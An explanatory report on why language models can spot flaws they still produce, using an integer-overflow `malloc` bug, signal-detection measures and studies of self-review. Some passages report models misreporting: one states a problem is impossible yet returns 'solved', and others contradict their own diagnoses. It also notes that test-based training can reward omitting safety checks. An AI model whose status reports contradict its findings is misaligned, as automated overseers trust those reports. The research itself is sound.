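# When AI models recognize flaws they still produce: telling inability from trained defaults and poor prompting

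## What it means for a model to recognize a flaw and still produce it

Large language models are often better at finding a fault in a piece of work than at keeping the same fault out of their own. Researchers have reported this in program code, engineering calculations, factual questions and replies to people in distress. They still disagree about the cause, which matters because a model that cannot avoid a fault needs a different remedy from one that can avoid it but doesn't.

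A case from programming shows the pattern. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked seven widely used models for ordinary pieces of security-sensitive code, such as a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory. For requests of this kind, all seven models typically wrote the line `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which requests a block of memory whose size is the number of integers times the bytes each one takes, usually four. This multiplication can overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits, so a product too large for those bits wraps round to a smaller one, like an odometer rolling over. With 32-bit arithmetic and n equal to 2^30 + 1, the true product is 2^32 + 4 bytes, but the computer keeps only the 4. The program gets room for a single integer and then writes about a billion more into memory it never reserved.

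The fault is familiar and has its own entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses (MITRE's *CWE-190*, "Integer Overflow or Wraparound"). The programmer can fix it by adding one `if` before the call, or by using an allocation function that takes the count and the size separately and multiplies them safely. *Deprecated Interfaces, Language Features, Attributes, and Conventions*, in the Linux kernel documentation, makes the second fix the rule for Linux programmers.

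Blain and Noiseux then took 89 pieces of code in which a theorem prover had confirmed a flaw, gave each back to the model that had written it, and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. However, where memory sizes have 64 bits, as on most current computers, the product fits for any ordinary n. The request did not mention the machine, so whether the missing check counts as a fault depends partly on facts the model did not have.

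### How the same model can do both

A language model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When writing the C function above, the model therefore had to choose the allocation size before it had written the rest of the function. It can write a correction later, but it cannot change a token already added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes newer "reasoning systems" that write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This gives them room to draft and check.

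Training starts with pre-training, in which developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. The model gains abilities this way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes an understanding of long multiplication. The model also learns whatever people habitually write, including their faults. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests, and it shifts which continuations are likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. A score carries information only about what the grader looked at, unlike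 an example to imitate, which carries information about every line.

None of these stages gives the model separate weights for writing and reviewing. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt as conditioning, meaning that the text so far determines which continuations are probable. After a request for a function that reads n integers, the probable continuation is that function as programmers usually write it. After a page of C and a request to list its security problems, the probable continuation is a list like those reviewers write, which often includes an unchecked multiplication inside `malloc`. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal language theory, argues more generally that generation and recognition differ in the computation they require and in how they fail, even when the architecture and weights are the same.

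The review prompt also makes the task easier, because a reviewer can see the whole text and has a hint that something may be wrong with it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) add in *The Future of Facts* that a yes-or-no verdict is a choice among very few tokens, while an answer is a sequence in which every step can go wrong. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with more exposure. It is less clear that this applies to the overflow check, which is a short, common idiom rather than a rare fact.

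In this report, recognition means that a model, when asked to review something, correctly judges that the work contains a given flaw. Production is a model's ordinary output when it is asked to do a task and not prompted to look for flaws. A recognition-production gap exists when a model recognizes a kind of flaw more reliably than it avoids or flags it in production. These terms describe only what models output and imply nothing about awareness. Davidson and colleagues call much the same thing a generation-verification gap. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a gap between knowing and acting, and studies it with science questions that look solvable but contain a fatal flaw.

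### Avoiding, repairing and flagging

A model that can recognize the missing overflow check could use that ability at several points. It could avoid the flaw by writing the check in the first place, repair it by going back over its draft and changing the line, or merely flag it with a comment that nothing limits the size of n.

A model can flag a flaw without being able to fix it, just as a reader can point out a gap in a proof without being able to fill it. A model may write faulty code because correct code is beyond its ability, but that doesn't explain why it fails to mention the fault when it writes the code if it recognizes the same fault on review. Inability could still be the cause if the model can't notice the fault while generating the code.

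In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured these abilities separately. They trained each model jointly on several tasks: answering a question, judging whether an answer has flaws, stating a flaw in words, and rewriting the answer. Because the same network did every task, differences between networks can't explain a gap between writing and criticism. On summaries, the models' yes-or-no judgments picked out better answers than their written criticisms did, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. On simple addition, the written criticisms did better. Rewriting improved the larger models' summaries but hardly improved those of small models. These models are old, but the separation between the abilities has held up.

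Current models also do this when the flaw is in the question. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave models 30 mechanics problems that a changed value or assumption had made physically impossible. Each reply had to end with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". In one problem, the data imply that the left end of a beam lifts by 3.49 mm, but the stated gauge reading has it moving down by 2.84 mm. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside, computed the lift-off correctly and reported "solved". Three recent models together failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw but still reported "solved", and 11 of them answered a corrected problem. A program reading only the status would have missed the warning that a person would see in the full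 reply.

Part of this may be due to the label, since "cannot solve" is an odd thing to report after solving a sensible neighbouring problem. When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" as the alternative and asked them to name the defect, rejections rose significantly in three of them. However, the new format also reduced correct solutions to the valid problems in three of the four models.

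A model can also notice a flaw and still not repair it. *CausalT5k* (2026) tests reasoning about cause and effect using claims that contain a trap, such as a hidden common cause. Five models named the trap in 77 to 91 per cent of cases, but in roughly half of all cases the final answer contradicted the diagnosis. The five include models as old as GPT-3.5, so that figure is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

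### Could do it, or does it as well as it could

In the essay *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI critique study, drew the distinction between capability and alignment that underlies most of this debate. A system is capable of a task if it could do it, and aligned on the task if it does it as well as it could. When a system does not do what its user intended, the cause is therefore a capability problem, an alignment problem or both.

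A capability problem and an alignment problem can look the same from outside. In Leike's example, a customer service representative doesn't answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, which would be a capability problem, or the employer may have forbidden staff to give it, which would be an alignment problem. The caller hears the same thing either way and would have to investigate the call centre to find out which it was. The burden of proof is also uneven, because showing misalignment requires showing that the system could have done the task, which is hard to prove when it didn't. The 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, proposed a formal test for misalignment.

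Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *DistressBench* with replies to simulated users in a suicidal crisis. Models often missed criteria that clinicians had written for a good reply, such as naming a suitable crisis service. A missing crisis line looks the same whether the model could not supply it or merely left it out. To distinguish the two, Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models its own reply beside one that met the missed criterion. In 85 per cent of the misses, weighted by importance, the model could pick the reply that met the criterion when shown the criterion, but did not otherwise choose that reply as the better message. In only 4 per cent, the model could not tell the two replies apart.

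That result is evidence against plain ignorance, but weaker evidence than it may seem. Rein and colleagues caution that a preference between two finished replies does not explain why the original reply left something out. The result also shows that the word "recognize" is ambiguous. A model may apply a standard correctly when told what it is and still not treat a breach of it as a fault worth fixing. In code, for example, a model might list a missing check in a security review but pick the shorter function without that check when asked only which of two functions is better.

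### Three explanations

Leike's distinction divides the possible causes into two groups. Dividing the alignment group again helps in choosing a remedy, and gives three possible explanations for the unguarded `malloc`.

One explanation is a capability failure, in which the model cannot avoid or flag the flaw while producing, even with a good request or a little training. This could happen even when the fix is a one-line check that the model is able to write. Nothing in the half-written function may lead the model to consider the danger when it chooses the allocation size, and it may do so only when given a finished program and asked to inspect it. The model would then have mastered reviewing code but not the harder task of writing it safely.

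In a disposition failure, by contrast, the model could avoid or flag the flaw and the situation calls for it, but its trained default favours the flawed output. Blain and Noiseux lean towards this explanation. They note that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks such checks, and suggest that models have absorbed the omission as the correct pattern. Later training could easily leave the habit in place, because if the score depends on passing tests and no test supplies a billion integers, including the check doesn't raise the score.

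In an elicitation failure, the model can avoid the flaw, and a better request or workflow gets it to do so without changing its weights. The user asked for a function that reads integers and got one. If the user had said that the file might come from an attacker, or had asked for a draft followed by a review and a correction, the model would have included the check.

The disposition and elicitation explanations both assume that the model has the ability, but they differ on why it goes unused. In an elicitation failure, the request left out something the model needed, as this one may have by not mentioning the machine. In a disposition failure, a competent programmer given the same request would have added the check, but training made the model more likely to leave it out. Every default comes from training, so one can also describe any elicitation failure as a bad default. Telling the two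 apart requires judging how much a user should have to spell out. Leike counts unstated wishes, such as not making things up, among the intentions that a system should serve. On that view, a request for a function is already a request for a safe one.

Varying the request helps distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the user adds that the function will read strangers' files on a 32-bit device. If the model now includes an overflow check, the first request was probably too thin. If it includes the check only when explicitly told to, it is following a default even though the situation clearly calls for a check. If it still omits the check, it may be unable to produce one, or the habit may be too strong for an instruction to change, and prompting alone cannot tell these apart. Blain and Noiseux found something close to this last case. When they instructed five models to guard against integer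 overflow, the results for memory allocation hardly changed. They take this as further evidence of a habit from the training data, but an inability to apply the knowledge while writing would look the same. The explanations can also be true together. A model might write safe allocations somewhat less well than it reviews them, have a habit of not trying, and also receive a vague request.

Each diagnosis calls for a different repair. If the model lacks the ability, developers have to train it further, or users have to rely on outside tools to catch the flaw. If the flaw is a trained default, developers need to change what training rewards, and adding "write secure code" to the prompt may do little. If the request was at fault, a better prompt or a second pass to review the output is enough, and retraining wastes effort. Even a model that cannot write secure code might still learn to say that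 its code is unsafe, which would let a person or another program step in.

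## How to measure the gap, and how a measurement can mislead

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of flawed items that it flags. The models that flagged 70 of their own 89 vulnerable programs had a hit rate of 79 per cent. That figure alone does not show that they recognized the flaws, because a reviewer that flags everything would score 100 per cent. Ruling this out requires the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly flags, which can't be calculated from a set in which every item is flawed.

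Adding a few sound items and reporting accuracy doesn't solve the problem. If 90 of 100 programs are flawed, a reviewer that flags all 100 is 90 per cent accurate even if it reads none of them. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of whether models can confirm a claimed location, avoids raw accuracy for this reason. The experimenter's sampling determines the ratio of flawed to sound items, so that ratio isn't evidence about the model.

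### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of human perception, separates two things that a hit rate mixes together: how well a reviewer can tell flawed items from sound ones, and how ready it is to say "flawed". The theory assumes that a reviewer has some amount of evidence against each item and flags the item when that evidence passes a threshold. Flawed items produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in units of the groups' spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

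d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. Suppose reviewer A flags 80 per cent of flawed items and 20 per cent of sound ones. Its d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and its c is 0, which means it has no bias for or against flagging. Reviewer B flags 80 per cent of both, so its d' is 0 and its c is −0.84. It can't tell flawed items from sound ones and is quick to flag either. A positive c would mean that a reviewer is reluctant to flag.

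In real reviews, c can shift a long way without any improvement in d'. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy versions of the same programs and asked whether each version met a written requirement. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) caught 97.6 per cent of the buggy programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and wrongly rejected 26.2 per cent of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it caught every buggy program but rejected 73.2 per cent of the correct ones. With the longer prompt, d' fell from about 2.6 to 2.1 and c from −0.6 to −1.7, so the hit rate alone would wrongly suggest that the model had become a better reviewer. A rate of exactly 100 per cent makes z infinite, so these figures use the usual correction, which adds half a case to each count and one to each total.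 The drop in d' is therefore less certain than the shift in c. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarms rose much less, from 26.2 to 36.0 per cent.

The distinction matters for the three explanations because sensitivity behaves more like an ability and the criterion more like a habit. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. In a separate test of 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. The criterion did not depend on size in the same way, and of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned toward acting and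 the other against it. Dong and colleagues could also shift the criterion through further training without a significant change in sensitivity.

A researcher could apply the same calculation to production by counting how often a model adds a warning to its flawed programs, and to its sound ones, while writing them. If d' is about as high as in review and only c has risen, the model can distinguish flawed programs from sound ones while writing but seldom adds a warning, which points to a disposition or elicitation failure. If d' falls to near zero, a capability failure becomes more plausible, although a model that never considers whether its program is flawed while writing would also have a d' near zero.

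The criterion also reflects biases unrelated to flaws. In four of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested with reversed questions, most of the apparent caution came from a preference for the word "No". The simple formula for d' assumes that evidence varies equally among flawed and sound items. Where it doesn't, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends measures built from confidence ratings, such as the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random flawed item gets a higher suspicion score than a random sound one. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a useful check on the theory itself, from a study in which models judged whether texts were AI-written. The prompt stated that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from AI, which should change a model's threshold but not its sensitivity.

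### What recognition is worth in production

Self-filtering means sampling several outputs from a model and keeping those the model itself judges sound. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, so 100 sampled answers contain 40 right and 60 wrong ones. Reviewers A and B from above then judge these answers.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it passes | 12 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
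| Right answers it passes | 32 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Share of passed answers that are right | 32/44 = 73% | 8/20 = 40% |

The hit rates are equal, but only A's recognition can improve production. B rejects 80 answers and leaves the proportion of right answers unchanged. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by (1 − false-alarm rate)/(1 − hit rate). For A this is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds from 2:3 to 8:3, and for B it is 1. A needs about 2.3 samples for every answer that passes.

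The example pools answers to many questions, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers to the same question vary. If the model gets the same 40 questions right and the other 60 wrong every time, resampling will never produce a right answer to those 60. Reviewer A can then warn the user about most of the wrong answers but can't replace them with right ones.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the improvement "verifier gain" and define it as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It is 33 percentage points for A and zero for B. They measured it for 37 models on nine problem sets and, in a subset of models, confirmed that it predicted the benefit of actually resampling up to ten times. Models gained least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from a different family checked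 them.

However, a model that gains little from self-filtering may still be good at recognizing its errors. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73 per cent from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2 per cent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that when models already check their work while solving, a second pass has few errors left to find. If so, the gain from self-filtering measures only the recognition ability that a model didn't already use while solving.

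### An early attempt at a common scale

The percentage of good summaries a model writes is hard to compare with the percentage of correct verdicts it gives, because the two have different chance levels. In their 2022 work on self-criticism, Saunders and colleagues therefore expressed every ability as the quality of an answer. G, for generation, is the average quality of a single sampled answer. For D, discrimination, the model samples N answers, rates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and submits the one it rates least likely to have one. For C, critique, the model writes a criticism of each answer, a person judges whether the criticism is valid and how severe it is, and the answer with the mildest valid criticism is submitted. D and C both use best-of-N sampling, with N = 2 in the main results.

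One version of the scale is a win rate against a single sample, which makes G 0.5 by definition. A perfect judge choosing between two answers reaches only 0.75, because half the time the single sample is already the better one. Best-of-N also compares answers to the same question, so a model can't score well just by recognizing which questions are hard.

Discrimination (D) and critiques (C) both beat generation (G), except on tasks that the models could not do at all. This means the models could recognize some flaws that they didn't avoid in their first answers. As they had on summaries, critiques lagged behind discrimination on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Critiques did better than discrimination on multiple-choice reading comprehension, as they had on addition.

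The two scores aren't quite comparable, so the lag doesn't necessarily show that the models hold back criticism. The judge helps C by throwing out bad guesses, so a model can propose a flaw it has little confidence in without being penalized. Saunders and colleagues point out that D may also get help in the summarization task, because a discriminator might recognize a particular human writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes, without having found one. The size and even the direction of the difference also depended on the task, and the models were trained without the reinforcement learning that is now usual.

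### Agreement is not correctness

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, propose a measure that needs no outside judgment of quality. They ask a model to write something with a stated property, then ask the same model whether the result has it. In one of their 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve it. In another, it answers a question correctly but with deliberately faulty reasoning, then judges whether the reasoning is faulty. The score is the rate at which the two steps agree, rescaled as (rate − chance)/(1 − chance) so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

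They ran 3,951 such instances on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule. Models scored an average of 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept, but −0.08, slightly worse than chance, when they had to recognize what was incomplete about an explanation they had been told to leave incomplete. Random variation seems to explain little of this. In a sample of instances run five times each, 92 per cent of runs agreed with the most common verdict.

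Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat clinical mistakes from a collection confirmed by physicians. They compared 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, adjusting for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions. Self-consistency scores 0.1 higher were associated with roughly 12 per cent higher odds of reproducing a known mistake (logistic coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036). This is the dilemma in the paper's title, since consistency is useful in an automated system and one would expect more consistent models to be the safer choice for a system that reviews its own work.

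The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because a model that has the same wrong idea when writing and when reviewing will agree with itself perfectly. A small gap between recognition and production can therefore come from bad reviewing as easily as from good writing. The evidence for the dilemma is fairly thin. It rests on differences between ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which concepts went wrong (0.147, p = 0.66). Leaving out the test with incomplete explanations substantially weakened the link.

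Mancoridis and Hitzig also list among their limitations that some models may tend to answer yes. In all four tests of reasoning, "yes" is the consistent reply, so a model that always said yes would score a perfect 1, even after the correction for chance. A disagreement also doesn't show which step failed, since a model that denies its reasoning is faulty may have failed to write faulty reasoning in the first place.

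### Controls that a sound study needs

Showing a recognition-production gap requires at least five controls: clean items, the model's own outputs, matched difficulty, neutral wording and repeated samples.

Clean items keep a researcher from mistaking a model's general suspicion for recognition. The best clean item is a corrected copy of a flawed one, as in Jin and Chen's pairs of programs. Someone also has to check that the clean items have no flaws. When Saunders and colleagues asked people to find faults in model-written summaries, the readers found some in 54 per cent of cases unaided and in 78 per cent with a model's suggestions. Researchers who relied on the unaided readers could have counted many fair criticisms as false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel instead judged the flags that AI systems raised on clean copies of scientific papers. For machine-learning papers,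 it rejected 67 per cent of the leading systems' flags about mathematics and 3 per cent of their flags about general issues. These percentages are shares of flags, not of clean items, so they can't be used to calculate d'.

Testing a model on its own outputs avoids giving it credit for catching mistakes it would never make. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that one reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A model may also have the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models failed to correct, on average, 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. To separate this from general leniency, *Verification Mirage* (2026) had every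 model judge wrong answers from itself and every other model, without revealing which model wrote them. Some reviewers accepted their own errors more readily, even after allowing for their overall leniency. Testing models only on their own outputs is not enough to rank them, because better models make subtler errors.

If the review items are easier than the production tasks, a gap may reflect only the difference in difficulty. The simplest remedy is to use the same problems for both. Flawed and sound items should also come from equally hard problems, or a reviewer could score well by flagging whatever looks hard. Zhou and colleagues found that reviewers accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder, while their detection of wrong ones showed no consistent trend. Acceptance fell partly because reviewers often solve the problem themselves for comparison. In 39 per cent of the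 reviews that rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, the reviewer's own working contained a mistake. For *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), Luo, Lin and colleagues chose convincing wrong answers to questions on which models wavered. Such answers separate strong reviewers from weak ones well, but they are a poor guide to how often reviewers would catch an ordinary mistake.

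Neutral wording avoids hinting at a flaw that the model is supposed to suspect on its own. "Does this code meet the requirement?" is closer to neutral than "Find the bug", and even asking for an explanation and a fix changed GPT-4o's verdicts. When the hidden flaw is in a question, asking whether the question makes sense suggests that it may not. Context can also act as a hint. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) examines cues such as whether code comes from a long-time or a first-time contributor, and argues that researchers must measure their effect on both vulnerable and harmless code. A cue that makes a model catch more flaws may only make it more likely to call any code flawed.

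Finally, repeated sampling keeps a researcher from treating one draw as the limit of what a model can do. If a model writes the sound version 10 per cent of the time, a single try will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and ten independent tries will all miss it about 35 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem to estimate such rates. Repetition also shows whether a flaw appears every time or only sometimes. Tan, Sun and colleagues, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call errors that persist across samples "self-consistent errors" and report that inconsistent errors become much less frequent in larger models. Self-filtering needs at least one sample without the flaw to select, so it can't remove a flaw that appears in all 64, however well the model recognizes it.

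## The case that the model cannot do better

If a flaw appears in all 64 of a model's samples, the simplest explanation is that the model can't produce anything better. This could be true even if the model spots the flaw when reviewing, because reviewing may be easier than writing for three reasons. Checking a solution can take less work than finding one. A writer has to commit to early words before seeing where they lead. A reviewer may also have only one question to consider, while a writer has to keep many in mind.

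### Checking can be easier than making

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Someone who factors 8,051 by trying the primes in order reaches a factor only at the 23rd prime, 83, but someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. A Sudoku checker looks for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while a solver may have to try many fillings and undo them. Most computer scientists believe that no method can close this gap for some problems, but this remains an open question, known as P versus NP. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to arguments, where a writer has to find a chain of deductions that reaches the conclusion, while a checker only has to test each link.

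A single network can judge answers much better than it writes them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses models that score an answer by how much more probable training has made it. It proves that such a model can learn to rank right answers above wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. For example, if that chance starts at one in a trillion and triples, the model will almost never write a right answer, even if it is an excellent judge.

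Some evidence from advanced mathematics suggests that models can recognize errors they still make. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the steps of their own solutions, and the share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would score the same on both, so the difference suggests that the models recognized some of their errors. This evidence is less convincing where a model got under half its steps right, because rejecting every step would also produce a higher grading score.

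For facts, the difficulty is recall. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of NBA basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80 per cent of correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of incorrect ones. That is usually enough to settle a dispute between two people over a score, but far too unreliable for finding a forgotten score by testing candidates. If each team could score anything from 80 to 129 points, there are 2,500 possible results, and wrongly accepting 12 per cent of them would leave about 300 false scores alongside the true one. Asking the models to reason for longer didn't meaningfully improve their recall.

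This argument suits proofs, obscure facts and intricate designs. It doesn't suit the missing overflow check, where there is almost nothing to search for.

### Writing before the consequences are visible

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses a puzzle to illustrate the problem with committing to an answer early. A pencil costs $2 more than a pen, and together they cost $2.50. The prompt requires the model to give the price of the pen before its reasoning. The right answer is 25 cents, but 50 cents is tempting. A model that starts with "50 cents" can't delete it and has to continue from a false statement.

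In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 was right on only 16.6 per cent of the questions. Both models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 wrote that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but when asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it answered no. When questioned separately about their own false claims, GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent of them and ChatGPT 67 per cent.

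The primality results are weaker evidence of recognition than the others. Every number in that test was prime, so a model biased toward answering "no" would get the primality question wrong and then correctly reject each factor. On the senator and flight questions, the wrong answer was "yes", so the same bias can't explain both steps.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adding "Let's think step by step" removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10 per cent for primes and 30 per cent for flights. The models couldn't solve the problems within the first word of their answers, but most of the errors were elicitation failures, because a better prompt fixed them without any change to the weights.

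A stricter test is whether a model can plan ahead without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows it, "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) succeeded consistently. In a similar test, smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but wrote "there are 1 dog". Even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. This is close to a pure capability failure, since the model has the relevant information but can't use it early enough. But the inability was partial, because the middle-sized models chose "an" more often when Hanna and Ameisen amplified the internal features representing the coming word.

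Current reasoning models can draft before they answer, which should make early commitment less of a problem. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), researchers cut off three models' reasoning on logic problems at different points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. Commitment to the final solution grew over much of the reasoning and jumped when the model first tried out an assignment. But a model with room to revise its answer may not do so. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models proposed only one distinct answer in 84 to 89 per cent of runs, although they typically restated it several times. That answer may often have been right, so the figure doesn't show that the checking was useless.

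Models may also have had little practice at correcting themselves in the middle of a text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) raises the possibility that training documents contain few examples of a mistake followed immediately by its correction. Published text usually contains only the corrected version.

### One question against many

Checking whether 10,733 is divisible by 3 takes one division, but proving by trial division that it is prime takes 27, one for each prime up to its square root. A reviewer who is given a specific question, such as whether a line of code is safe, has a similar advantage over a programmer, who has to think of the question as well as answer it.

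The reviewer's advantage over the writer grows with the number of things to remember. Suppose a program needs 50 precautions and a model remembers each one 98 per cent of the time. If the lapses are independent, the model will include all 50 in only about 36 per cent of the programs it writes (0.98^50). An equally reliable reviewer, asked about any one precaution, will answer correctly 98 per cent of the time.

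Forgetting to consider a danger explains the gap between writing and review only when the review prompt is more specific than the writing prompt. Blain and Noiseux asked only for a general security review, and naming integer overflow in the writing instructions hardly helped, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the unguarded `malloc`.

### Naming a fault is not repairing it

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied whether models can use a diagnosis. They asked eight leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Each session called for four items, each with a tempting wrong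 answer and a single right one, and none copied from the test's published items. In half the sessions the models invented the items, and in the rest they looked for suitable existing trick questions.

Of 256 first attempts, 59 were valid, a mean of 0.9 per session. The models then explained why their failed items had failed, wrote advice for themselves and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23 to 44 per cent, but 85 per cent of the failed second attempts had the same type of fault as before. Just telling a model to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement came from trying again.

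The repetition is less striking than it sounds, because most failures fell into a few categories and chance alone would have produced a repeat rate of 75 per cent. The scoring was also strict, since an objection from any one of three language-model judges was enough to fail an item, and the judges' combined verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human raters. More importantly, the judges found the faults and the models being tested only had to explain them, so the study tests whether models can repair a fault after it has been diagnosed rather than whether they can recognize it.

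It still shows why a correct diagnosis may not be enough. "This copies a published item" rules out one candidate, but the model still has to find another that meets every rule. Changing the bat-and-ball question enough to make it new might also remove the tempting wrong answer. Repair can also fail in a more basic way. Weatherhead and colleagues say that models can list the published items when asked, yet o4-mini chose a well-known one about lily pads after reasoning that it was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it justified and repeated that choice. By contrast, a model that notices a missing overflow check knows almost exactly what to add.

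### An ability that works only some of the time

A model may also avoid a flaw on only some attempts. Suppose it writes a necessary check 70 per cent of the time and notices a missing one 95 per cent of the time. This recognition-production gap does not have to come from a tendency to favour the flawed version. The model may simply write less reliably than it reviews.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separated systematic errors from random ones by sampling the same model at least 30 times per question. They used a standard decomposition:

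error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from one another. Variance divided by total error is called "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model goes wrong in the same way every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

If a flaw is either present or absent, and p is the share of attempts that contain it, then under squared error the total error is p, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Two models might each produce the flaw in 30 per cent of their outputs across ten tasks. The first produces it in 30 per cent of attempts at every task, so its error-incoherence is 0.7. The second produces it in every attempt at three tasks and never in the other seven, so its error-incoherence is 0. With one sample per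 task, the two could look identical. Thirty samples per task would show that the first model can do all ten tasks without the flaw, so self-filtering could help it, but would give no such evidence for the second model on the three tasks where it always produces the flaw.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged but left the bias unchanged.

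Critics object to how the study interprets these results. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model can be consistently wrong through lack of ability as well as through an inclination towards the wrong result. A reply from the study's side accepts that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency of errors across samples. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the link with length may come from the questions, since a long argument can plausibly support more answers than a short one. Neither objection undermines repeated sampling as a method, but RobertM's limits what it can tell us about the three explanations, because a flaw in all 30 samples could come from either inability or habit.

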